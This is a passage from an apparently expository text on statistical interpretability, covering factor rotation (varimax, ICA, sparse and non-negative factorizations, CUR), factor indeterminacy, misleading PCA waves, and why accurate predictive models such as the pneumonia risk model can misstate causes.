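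Rotation also preserves distances. Films 1 and 3 are at (6, 4) and (6, −4) on the SVD axes, and at about (7.1, 1.4) and (1.4, 7.1) on the genre axes. They are 8 apart on both sets of axes, as are their columns in the original table. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* remain neighbours however we rotate the Netflix map, so a recommender can use closeness without anyone interpreting the axes. The scale of the factors must be fixed first, though, because stretching one factor changes distances as well as cosines.

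The subspace itself becomes arbitrary if the analyst keeps only some of the components whose singular values are tied. Suppose we keep one component of the original hours-watched table, where both singular values are 10. The "everything" component predicts 2.5 hours in every cell. The "genre one" component predicts 5 hours where that genre's fans watch its films and zero everywhere else. Both have a squared error of 100, which the Eckart–Young theorem shows is the lowest possible with one component, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Yet for each of a genre-two fan's favourite films, the first predicts 2.5 hours and the second predicts zero. Cutting where the singular values drop sharply is therefore safer.

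The effect of rotating the components also depends on the model fitted to them. If a bank compresses its customer records to ten components and fits an ordinary linear regression to them, rotating the components changes the ten weights but not the predictions. The bank can also convert those weights into one weight per original column, and these don't depend on the rotation. A decision tree, however, splits on one component at a time, so a rotation changes which splits are available and can change the fitted tree and its predictions for particular customers.

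## Rotated, sparse and non-negative factors, and what they leave unresolved

SVD returns one of infinitely many sets of axes that describe the same subspace, and often not the one a person would choose. Statisticians have several ways to look for more readable components. Some only rotate the axes, which leaves the fit unchanged, while others increase the error.

| Method | What it looks for | When it identifies the factors | Cost in fit |
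|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | a rotation with a few large weights and many near zero | the factors are independent and mostly close to zero | none |
| Independent component analysis | components that are statistically independent | at most one factor follows a bell curve | none |
| Sparse PCA | high variance from a few columns | the true components use few columns, and no others do as well | less variance captured |
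| Non-negative factorization | parts that add up and never cancel | the table has enough zeros in the right places | from none to large |
| CUR | actual rows and columns | it does not look for hidden factors | small, if it may use extra rows and columns |

### Varimax rotation

Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958, looks for the rotation R that makes the fourth powers of the weights add up to as much as possible:

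maximise Σ ([UR]ᵢₗ)⁴

Here U holds the components as columns, and the sum runs over all its entries. The full formula has a second term, but Rohe and Zeng (2020) point out in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that this term is constant when the components are perpendicular. A rotation can't change the sum of the squares, so the sum of the fourth powers grows only if the squares concentrate on fewer entries.

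In the two-genre table, SVD gave the films the lists ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1). The fourth powers of their eight entries add up to 0.5. Rotating the lists by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. This gives (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, which are the two genres. Their fourth powers add up to 1, the highest total any rotation can reach.

Rotating the viewers' lists in the same way gives the two groups of fans. The two rotations turn the singular values 12 and 8 into a two-by-two table, with 10 for each group's own genre and 2 for the other. Multiplying each entry by the viewer's weight and the film's weight, both 1/√2, gives back the ratings of 5 and 1. This would not have worked after subtracting each film's average, because only one component would remain, leaving nothing to rotate. Rohe and Zeng advise against subtracting averages when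 each case belongs to exactly one group.

Many statisticians have distrusted rotation. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, every rotation fits equally well, so the fit cannot show which factors are the real ones. Yet textbooks that explain this result also report that rotated factors are often easier to interpret.

Rohe and Zeng resolve the conflict with a theorem by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian stays the same under every rotation. A plot of two independent Gaussian factors is a round cloud, which gives no reason to choose one rotation over another. If each factor is instead zero for most cases, the points form streaks along the two axes, and a rotation that lines up with the streaks reflects structure in the data.

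Their condition uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are:

κ = E(X − μ)⁴ / (E(X − μ)²)²

Rohe and Zeng prove that, given enough data, varimax recovers independent factors, apart from their signs, if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Any factor that is exactly zero in more than five sixths of cases meets this condition. For example, a topic that is simply present in one newspaper article in ten and absent from the rest has a kurtosis of 8.1. The condition is not necessary. Varimax also found a genre that covered half the films, with a kurtosis of only 1, because every film belonged to exactly one genre.

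Analysts can check plots of the components for streaks before trusting a rotation. Rohe and Zeng computed 50 components from a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words, and removed 12 that reflected relatively few articles. Plots of the leading components showed streaks that were not aligned with the axes, and varimax rotated them into alignment.

If the factors are nearly Gaussian, the streaks are faint and the method needs far more data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size, which is the larger of two terms. One term is proportional to 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the kurtosis, so it grows a hundredfold if κ falls from 4 to 3.1. Varimax may need fewer samples than this, since nobody has shown that the bound is tight.

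*Co-factor analysis of citation networks* (Hayes and Rohe, 2024) applies varimax to 2 million citations among 237,794 statistics papers. Most of the factors are easy to name. One has the top words "false", "discovery", "multiple", "rate", "testing" and "controlling", so it is clearly about multiple testing. The boundaries between factors look less natural. Of the 30 factors that describe how papers get cited, four concern the lasso (a regression method that sets many weights to zero) and its close relatives. With fewer factors, these four might well have merged into one.

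Huth and Beranová (2021) complain in *How to Recognize a True Mode of Atmospheric Circulation Variability* that climate researchers still often use unrotated components, although several studies have shown that finding real circulation patterns requires rotation.

### Independent components and prescribed zeros

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. Suppose half of a company's customers subscribe to a sports channel, half subscribe to a film channel, and the two choices are independent. If each choice is scored as +1 or −1, both scores have a variance of 1 and they are uncorrelated. PCA therefore cannot distinguish them from axes turned by 45 degrees, which compare "both channels" with "neither" and "sport only" with "films only". The turned axes are also uncorrelated, but they are not independent,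 because a customer with a non-zero score on one always scores zero on the other. ICA therefore returns the two original choices.

Varimax would pick the wrong axes here because it selects the higher kurtosis, and the original scores have a kurtosis of 1 while the rotated ones have a kurtosis of 2. Versions of ICA based on kurtosis select the value furthest from 3 in either direction. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independence identifies the sources, apart from order, sign and scale, as long as no more than one is Gaussian. Applying ICA to components that PCA has already found changes only the axes within their subspace, so it doesn't affect the fit.

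Human traits are often unlikely to be independent. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (Cui and Xu, 2026) quotes the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wrote in 1947 that requiring mental traits to be uncorrelated is as unnecessary as requiring it of height and weight. But allowing correlated factors makes them harder to identify, because the analyst can then replace the factors with almost any mixture of them, not only a rotation. Fixing K correlated factors takes at least K² constraints, or 25 for a questionnaire that measures five personality traits.

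Researchers can supply these constraints from theory by requiring certain weights to be zero. For example, they might decide that a question about enjoying parties depends on extraversion but not directly on conscientiousness. Cui and Xu work out which patterns of zeros are enough. If there are only just enough zeros, they generally select one of many solutions that fit equally well, so the data can't show that the zeros are wrong. Any further zeros restrict the fit and can be tested.

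The same problem arises when the test-takers are language models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) fits a factor model to their right and wrong answers on test questions, partly to rank their capabilities. Rotation leaves the predicted answers unchanged but can change the ranking on any one factor, so the analyst has to fix the axes before ranking the language models.

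### Sparse and non-negative components

Sparse PCA restricts the number of columns that a component can use. If Σ is the table of variances and covariances, the method looks for a list of weights v that solves

maximise vᵀΣv, with |v| = 1 and at most s non-zero weights

Suppose three test scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The ordinary first principal component weights all three equally and has a variance of 2, two thirds of the total. A sparse component limited to two tests has a variance of at most 1.5. Any two of the tests reach that maximum, so the choice of which to omit is arbitrary. A reader who sees only the result could easily conclude that the omitted test measures something different.

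Rohe and Zeng point out that sparse PCA assumes the principal components themselves have few non-zero weights, while varimax assumes only that some rotation of them does. The SVD components of the two-genre table contain no zeros. Restricting the first component to two films would give one of the genres but increase the squared error. Adding a second component for the other two films would reduce the error to zero, so in this table sparsity doesn't increase the error once there are enough components.

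Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table A by a product WH in which no entry of W or H is negative:

minimise the total squared error of A − WH, with W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

Each row of H is a part, and W gives the amount of each part in each row of the table. Because no entry is negative, parts can't cancel, which rules out a component such as "genre one minus genre two". Non-negativity still doesn't determine what the parts are. For the two-genre table, H could have the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so that the parts are the genres and a fan of genre one is five units of that genre plus one of the other. H could equally have the rows (5, 5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 5, 5), so that the parts are two kinds of viewer and each viewer is one unit of one kind and none of the other.

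Both versions reproduce the table exactly, as does every version between them. The rows (1, 1, t, t) and (t, t, 1, 1) work for any t from 0 to 0.2, and at t = 0.2 they are the two kinds of viewer on a different scale. Above 0.2, some entries of W would have to be negative.

Zeros in the table can remove this freedom. In the earlier table of hours watched, nobody watched anything outside their favourite genre. A part that mixed the genres would give these viewers hours of films they never watched, and no other part could subtract them. So the genres are the only two-part solution, except for changes in scale and order. SVD had the opposite problem, with stable axes for the ratings but arbitrary ones for the hours.

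Ruling out negative numbers can also make the fit worse. Suppose four viewers each watch two of four films: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. SVD can reproduce this table with three components, because the first and last viewers together watch the same films as the other two, but an exact non-negative factorization needs four. Finding the best non-negative factorization is NP-hard in general, and the usual algorithms can stop at different solutions depending on their starting values.

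### Using actual rows and columns

CUR avoids hidden factors altogether. It approximates a table by C × U × R, where C contains some of the table's own columns, R contains some of its own rows, and U is a small matrix that links them. Bodor and colleagues describe how the method chooses columns. It first runs SVD, keeps k components, and gives column j the score

πⱼ = (1/k) × (the sum of the squares of column j's weights on the k components)

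These leverage scores add up to 1 over all columns. The method then picks columns at random, favouring those with high scores, and does the same for rows. Because a rotation leaves each sum of squares unchanged, the scores depend on the subspace and not on the particular axes SVD returns.

In the two-genre table, all four films have a score of ¼. If C contains films 1 and 3 and R contains viewers 1 and 3, CUR reproduces the table exactly. If C contains films 1 and 2, which have identical ratings, the squared error is at least 89, even though SVD with two components has no error. This is why the guarantees require more than k columns. Bodor and colleagues' software also has an option to avoid columns similar to those already chosen.

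Drineas and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖A − CUR‖ ≤ (1 + ε) ‖A − Aₖ‖

where Aₖ is the best approximation with k components, which SVD provides, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the total squared error. With ε = 0.1, the error is at most 10% above the SVD optimum, or 21% in squared terms. In one version of the theorem, the number of columns is proportional to k² log(1/δ)/ε², and the number of rows to the square of the number of columns times log(1/δ)/ε². Halving ε therefore requires four times as many columns and 64 times as many rows. CUR gets close to the SVD optimum only by using more pieces than SVD does.

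*CUR decomposition* (Cameron, 2021) describes how the guarantees developed. Suppose a table has a total size ‖A‖ of 100, the SVD error ‖A − Aₖ‖ is 5, and ε is 0.1. A 2006 method guaranteed an error of at most ‖A − Aₖ‖ + ε‖A‖, which is 15. The 2008 theorem lowers this to 5.5. A 2009 version has a bound of (2 + ε)‖A − Aₖ‖, which is 10.5.

The pieces are easy to understand if the original rows and columns are. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry*, a review of methods for mapping chemicals in tissue, notes that CUR describes the data with measured images and spectra, and that the decomposition is non-negative because the measurements are. C and R are non-negative in that case, but U may not be. In the film example, U has two entries of −1/24.

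Bodor and colleagues tested the method on 31 tumour samples of three types. They judged by eye, from a plot, that the 27 genes with the highest leverage scores separated the types about as well as all 5,520 genes did. In the larger data set with the blood-forming and malignancy axes, about 150 genes separated the groups better than the full set did, but they measured separation by the typical distance between samples from different groups. This measure ignores the spread within each group, so genes that vary a lot for any reason could do well on it. A gene with a high leverage score helps to describe the table, but another gene with nearly the same measurements might have served equally well.

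### One factor, many versions

Even when there is only one factor, and therefore nothing to rotate except its sign, the data may not determine it. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, examines this problem in the common factor model:

x = Λξ + ε

Here x holds p observed variables, such as a person's scores on p tests. The m common factors in ξ, such as general ability, affect several tests, and Λ gives the strength of each effect. Each test also has a unique factor in ε, which covers everything else that affects it. Every person therefore has p known scores and m + p unknown factors. For example, four tests of one ability give four equations with five unknowns. Testing more people improves the estimates of Λ, but each new person adds five more unknowns.

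The best estimate of a person's ability is a weighted sum of their scores. Let R² be the squared correlation between this estimate and the factor. If we scale the factor to have a variance of 1, the estimate has a variance of only R². To build a variable with all the properties that the model requires of the factor, we can add a random number e with a variance of 1 − R² that has nothing to do with the test scores:

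version 1 = estimate + e

version 2 = estimate − e

Both versions have a variance of 1 and the correct correlation with every test. In each case we can define the unique factors as whatever is left of the scores, and these also behave as the model says they should. The correlation between the two versions is

R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

Louis Guttman derived this bound in the 1950s. It is the lowest correlation that two valid versions of a factor can have, and it is zero when R² = 0.5. The estimate then has a correlation of 0.71 with the factor, which many researchers would consider good, yet two uncorrelated versions of the factor fit the model equally well. Someone with an average estimate and an e of 0.7 is well above average in ability on one version and well below average on the other.

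The problem shrinks as the number of tests grows. If each of p tests shares 20% of its variance with the ability, then R² = 0.2p / (1 + 0.2(p − 1)).

| Tests | R² | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 396 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears completely only as the number of variables goes to infinity. Each factor must also influence a fixed share of the variables, with effects that don't fade towards zero, because adding variables unrelated to a factor would not help determine it. Peeters concludes that the model may be unsuited to traditional psychological surveys but works well for data with thousands of variables, such as gene measurements or detailed images.

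Sparsity can also make a factor much less well determined. If an analyst forces 24 of the 36 tests to have zero weight, only 12 remain to determine the factor, and the lowest correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Peeters therefore prefers to fit all the weights freely and then rotate them, which makes many of them small without discarding what they contribute.

The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that there was no special problem here. On this view, the factor is a random variable, and the data give a posterior probability distribution for its value. If a person's estimated ability from four tests is average, their actual ability has a 95% chance of lying between −1.39 and 1.39. Reporting this range accurately conveys what can be inferred from the tests. A 1996 special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research* brought the two camps together, but they did not agree.

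Peeters accepts that researchers should report the uncertainty but denies that this solves the problem, because the estimates still lack properties that the model assigns to the factor. For example, their variance is too small. Bartholomew's answer seems sufficient for judging how sure we can be about one person's score, but it doesn't identify which variable the factor is. The random number e could be anything unrelated to the test scores, perhaps even shoe size, so we can't tell from the weights alone that the factor is intelligence.

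Peeters finds the same problem in variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn hidden variables from which they can generate data. Training sometimes ends in "posterior collapse", where the model's estimates of the hidden variables no longer depend on the data. Researchers usually attribute this to the training method, but Peeters sees it as an extreme form of indeterminacy. Peeters argues that indeterminacy gets worse in higher layers, where each hidden variable has fewer variables below it to determine its value. This argument is a thought experiment, easiest to follow for linear models, and training may still be part of the explanation for the collapse.

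Peeters takes the pragmatic view that we can treat a factor as real if the model describes well how the data arose and the factor is well determined, even if nobody can name it. The first condition is hard to check, because some patterns are stable and appear in data with thousands of variables, yet still mislead people about what produced them.

### Waves from smooth data

From 1978 onwards, Paolo Menozzi, Alberto Piazza and Luca Cavalli-Sforza mapped the principal components of human genetic data. They interpreted the broad gradients across continents in these maps as traces of ancient migrations, such as the spread of farming into Europe from the Near East. In *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008), Novembre and Stephens showed that PCA produces similar gradients and waves even without such migrations, as long as people who live near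 each other are genetically more similar than people who live far apart.

A small example shows why. Suppose eight villages surround a lake, and people marry only within their own village or into the next one. The frequency of a gene in each village has a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.4 with each of the two neighbouring villages, and none with the rest. The principal components are then waves around the lake, and a component with w complete waves has a variance of

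1 + 0.8 cos(2πw/8)

This is 1.8 for w = 0, where all the villages vary together, and falls to 1.57 for one wave, 1 for two, 0.43 for three and 0.2 for four. The largest component after the shared one is a single wave, with high values on one side of the lake and low values on the other. This pattern looks as if a population had arrived on one shore and spread, although every village in the example has the same relationship with its neighbours. The position of the peak is also arbitrary, because two single-wave components have the same value and any rotation of them is equally good.

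*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link between components and waves for grids of any dimension, as long as the same rules hold at every point. For villages along a coast, the first component after the shared one would be a gradient from one end to the other, and the next would be high at both ends and low in the middle.

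*Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post about Novembre and Stephens's paper, mentions that the waves also appear in the genes of greenish warblers, whose populations form a ring in which neighbours are more alike. The post adds that the result does not rule out ancient human expansions, but means that these maps are poor evidence for them. Geneticists can still use principal components to correct for ancestry when they look for genes linked to disease, since that does not require knowing how a gradient arose.

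*A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) gives a more positive account. A sample's position on the components follows from the average time since each pair of samples shared an ancestor. Migration, isolation and mixing change those times, so researchers can predict the plot a proposed history would produce. They can't reliably infer the history from the plot, because any two histories with the same average times would give the same plot.

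Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, built a version of PCA that models the effect of distance separately, so that the remaining components can show other structure. How well the correction works depends on the accuracy of its assumption about how similarity falls with distance.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings over time. Maxwell Shinn called the resulting patterns "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), they can come from noise, smooth change over time, or small differences in timing between recordings. Each component has its own frequency, and the slower ones account for more of the variance.

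Differences in timing are easy to work through. Suppose a brain cell's activity rises and falls once in every trial, following a curve f(t), but starts slightly early or late by an amount s. For small shifts,

f(t − s) ≈ f(t) − s f′(t) + ½ s² f″(t)

Once the average is subtracted, trials differ mainly by f′, which goes up and then down through zero. The next component is roughly f″, which has three alternating humps. Plotted in order, these components look like oscillations of increasing frequency, although the cell's activity only rose and fell once in each trial. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) conclude that PCA optimises a particular statistical property, which need not lead to the most intuitive explanation.

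An analyst can guard against this by looking for the oscillation in individual recordings, or by simulating equally smooth data with no oscillation and comparing the components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* considers the problem for a neural network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The network represented each number of protons by a list of numbers, and the first two principal components of those lists showed a repeating pattern and a split between even and odd numbers. The paper argues that noise would not produce such rich structure. The even-odd split is the more convincing evidence. The first components of smooth data are slow waves, but a pattern that alternates at every step is the fastest wave possible, like the four waves around the lake, which had the smallest variance. Physicists also have an independent reason to expect the split, because protons in a nucleus tend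 to pair up. A slow repeating pattern would be weak evidence without a comparison to simulated smooth data.

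## Why an accurate predictor can misstate causes

Principal components can suggest migrations that never happened, but nobody selects them for how well they predict an outcome. A model with low test error can also misstate causes, because test error measures only how close its predictions are on new cases. The model can predict those cases well with a false account of what produces the outcome, even if it is simple enough to read.

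### Explaining and predicting

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) distinguishes two uses of statistical models. An explanatory model tests a causal theory, so its form should match the theory. A predictive model only has to predict new cases accurately from their known features. The two aims call for different features. A researcher explaining why a wine turned out well would include the barrel it aged in, but a prediction made while the grapes are still on the vine cannot use that feature. Gaps in a company's financial statements may help to predict fraud even if they do not cause it.

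Researchers often confuse prediction with causal explanation. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, only seven of which included proper predictive modelling or testing. A common mistake is to treat a good fit to existing data as predictive power. The opposite mistake is to treat predictive success as evidence for a causal account. Ptolemy's astronomy puts the earth at the centre of the universe, yet navigators kept using it long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

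### A false model that predicts better

The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in the outcome that no model could predict from the features. Bias is the gap between the true expected outcome and the model's average prediction over many possible training samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training sample to the next. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while someone making predictions wants the smallest total of all three and may do better with a false model if it lowers variance by more than it raises bias.

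Shmueli works this out for linear regression. In the simplest version, two features really do affect the outcome:

y = a x₁ + b x₂ + ε

Here ε is noise with variance s². Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. With n training cases, least squares estimates each weight with a variance of s²/n. An error in the weight of x₂ shifts each prediction by that error times x₂, and because x₂² averages 1, this adds s²/n to the expected squared error. The weight of x₁ adds the same amount. If we leave x₂ out, we no longer have to estimate its weight, but every prediction misses b x₂, which adds b² on average. The two models therefore have these expected errors:

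true model: s² + s²/n + s²/n

false model: s² + s²/n + b²

The false model is more accurate whenever b² is less than s²/n. With b = 0.2 and s² = 4, the two models are equally accurate at n = 100 training cases.

| Training cases | Cost of omitting x₂ (b²) | Cost of estimating its weight (s²/n) | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | false |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | tie |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.02 | true |

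Taking square roots shows that the false model predicts better when the omitted effect is smaller than s/√n, the standard error of its estimated weight. Including the effect therefore improves predictions once it exceeds one standard error, whereas the usual test of statistical significance requires an estimate of about two. At 200 cases the effect is 1.4 standard errors, so including it improves the predictions even though it would not be significant in most samples.

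In this example the false model is wrong only in giving x₂ no effect, and its weight for x₁ is still right on average. If the features are correlated, the weight for x₁ is wrong too. It averages a + ρb, where ρ is the correlation, because it includes part of the effect of x₂. Leaving out x₂ now adds only b²(1 − ρ²) to the expected squared error, because x₁ partly substitutes for it. If ρ is 0.9, the false model predicts better up to about 526 cases. If a is 0.5, its weight for x₁ averages 0.68, so the more accurate model also overstates the effect of x₁ by more than a third.

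Shmueli cites a general result by Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007) that covers any number of omitted features. The false model is more likely to predict better when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the features are strongly correlated or the sample is small. More data helps, because s²/n shrinks while b² stays the same. With a million cases and uncorrelated features, the false model in the example would predict better only if the omitted effect were smaller than 0.002. But some other errors about causes are much harder to fix with more data.

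### Features that stand in for one another

The lasso sets many of a linear regression's weights to zero by penalising their size. It minimises

Σ (y − prediction)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where the β's are the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is tempting to read the features that remain as a list of the ones that matter.

*Machine Learning*, an article for economists by Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), shows why this is risky. They used 150 variables from the 2011 American Housing Survey to predict the logarithm of a home's value. They fitted their models to 10,000 homes and tested them on another 41,808. The lasso accounted for 43.3% of the variation among the test homes, compared with 41.7% for ordinary regression and 45.5% for a random forest. The lasso gave no weight to the number of dining rooms.

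They then randomly divided all the homes into ten parts of about 5,000 and fitted a lasso to each, with the same λ every time so that differences in tuning couldn't affect the results. Each lasso left out more than half the variables, but one often dropped a variable that another kept. They report in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that few patterns were stable, although predictive accuracy stayed roughly constant.

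Suppose floor area affects prices and accounts for 25% of their variation, while the number of rooms has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with floor area. Rooms alone would then account for 22.6% of the variation. In a little under one in five samples of 100 homes, rooms would by chance correlate with price more strongly than area does. A lasso with a penalty strong enough to allow only one feature would then select rooms instead of area and still predict almost as well. With 5,000 homes, it would almost never select rooms. But if the effect of area were a tenth as large, it would select rooms in nearly three in ten samples of that size.

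An ordinary regression with both features would have large standard errors, from which a reader could tell that the data can't separate their effects. When a lasso sets one feature's weight to zero, the reader gets no sign of this problem. Dropping that feature can also distort the remaining weights, just as leaving out x₂ distorted the weight of x₁.

Mullainathan and Spiess cite a proof that, given enough data, the lasso finds the right features if only a few matter and the others are at most weakly related to them. Their ten refits suggest that house prices don't meet this condition, and many social data sets probably don't either. Mullainathan and Spiess mention that someone might take the weight on race in a model of wages as a measure of discrimination. A weight of zero would not rule out discrimination, because the model could pick up the same differences through other features. Chang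 and colleagues make this point about GAMs that use few features, with postal codes as the substitute for race.

Caraker and colleagues found the same instability in feature rankings for black-box models. A lasso model is easier to read than a forest, but it doesn't show which of two interchangeable features is the cause.

### Predicting the results of past decisions

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one data set, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A third method produced rules that were less accurate but readable. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely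 to die than other patients.

The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care because they considered them to be in great danger, and the treatment worked so well that these patients' death rate fell below average. Caruana (2017) adds in the lecture slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics is as accurate as it can be, both on past patients and on a test set from the same hospitals, where doctors gave asthmatics the same care. A model that predicted 20% would have a higher test error, although a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs the 20% figure. More data of the same kind would make the 5% estimate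 more precise without moving it toward 20%.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain. They chose logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see and change that weight.

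About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted GAMs to another data set from the same project. It had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For this they used 3,956 features, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

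| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GAM with pair terms was the most accurate model for pneumonia and about as accurate as boosting for readmission. The pneumonia test set probably contained fewer than 500 deaths, so gaps of a few thousandths there could be chance. Either way, these readable models lost little or no accuracy.

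The pneumonia model had 56 terms, each with its own plot. The asthma plot immediately showed the old pattern, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk. Other plots showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, probably because those patients got faster or more aggressive care. The rules from the 1990s had not included these two patterns. According to the abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the original neural network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing.

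Some plots showed how staff had recorded the data. The predicted risk was lower for patients with a blood urea reading of zero, which usually meant nobody had measured it, presumably because the patient looked healthy. The recorded heart rate was also zero for 91% of patients, and no readings fell between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered normal rates as zero.

Chang and colleagues found a similar trace in intensive care records. Doctors often skip a lung function test for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing results with the average, 332. A GAM built from trees showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. A GAM with smooth curves blurred the drop and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values. How much an analyst can learn from a readable model therefore depends partly on how the model is fitted.

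A doctor can correct the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing its plot so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Deletion stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the correct figure has to come from medical knowledge, because the data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Refitting the model without the asthma column might not work as well, because the curves for related features, such as chronic lung disease, could change to compensate.

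Whether the original model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A hospital deciding whether to change that care needs to predict how many would die if it did.

Past decisions can also determine which outcomes the data include. Mullainathan and Spiess give the example of a judge who must predict whether a defendant would commit a crime if released before trial. The records show what released defendants did, but not what the jailed ones would have done. If judges jail defendants who seem dangerous for reasons that don't appear in the records, the released defendants will look safer than the whole group.

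The pneumonia case is often used as an argument for readable models, and it is a good one, but it depended on doctors already knowing that asthma is dangerous. A false pattern that fits what people expect is much harder to catch. For example, the plot for age has a small jump in risk at 67. Caruana and colleagues plausibly suggest that retirement may have changed patients' activity or health insurance. They also warn that such details could come from overfitting or from correlation with another feature, including one that nobody measured. We can't tell from the plot which explanation is right.

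### What a causal reading requires

A causal claim is about what would happen to the outcome if someone changed a feature. An analyst needs a causal specification to derive such a claim from a fitted model. The specification can be a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects.

Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that partial dependence, which sets one feature to the same value for everyone and averages the predictions, uses the same formula as a standard method for estimating causal effects. That method is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment:

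E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] P(C = c)

The left side is the average outcome if someone set X to x for every case. On the right, C stands for the other features, and the sum runs over their possible combinations. If the model's predictions are close to the true averages on the right, the partial dependence curve estimates the effect of X when two conditions hold:

- No feature in C is an effect of X.
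- C blocks every "back-door path" between X and Y, which is a path in the graph that starts with an arrow pointing into X. The usual example is a common cause of X and Y.

Suppose being a student affects both a card customer's balance and their chance of default, and balance also affects default. If these are the only causal links, a model with both features meets the conditions for balance, because it includes the common cause, student status. But if losing a job also raises balances and causes defaults, and the bank doesn't record job losses, the second condition fails and the curve for balance probably overstates the effect of balance on default.

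The same model fails the first condition for student status, because student status affects balance. Like the −0.65 weight in the default formula, the partial dependence for students leaves out the extra risk from their larger balances. At best it shows the direct effect, the part that does not pass through balance. A readable model can therefore contain both a curve that estimates a total effect and one that does not, and telling them apart requires the causal graph.

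Adding a feature can also make a model more misleading about causes, even if it improves the predictions. Suppose bank staff flag an account if the balance is high or the customer has lost a job. Flagged customers with low balances must have lost their jobs. If the model includes the flag but not job loss, a low balance can appear to increase risk because it indicates job loss among flagged customers.

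Zhao and Hastie apply the conditions to data on 506 areas around Boston, where researchers in the 1970s had studied what people would pay for clean air. They assume that air pollution does not affect the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those features block all the back-door paths. Under these assumptions, results from random forests and two other tree-based methods suggest that pollution hardly affects house prices until it reaches a high level, and then prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether it comes from something the data don't include.

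A feature's total effect can differ greatly from its direct effect, as with distance from the main employment centres and home prices. In the raw data, homes farther out tend to be worth more. In the random forest's curves, which hold crime and the other features fixed, greater distance lowers the price, mainly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie explain that people may pay to live near work but avoid central areas because of problems such as crime. Both trends can be right, because only the second holds those problems fixed. The second trend can be read as a direct effect only if nothing unmeasured influences both crime and prices.

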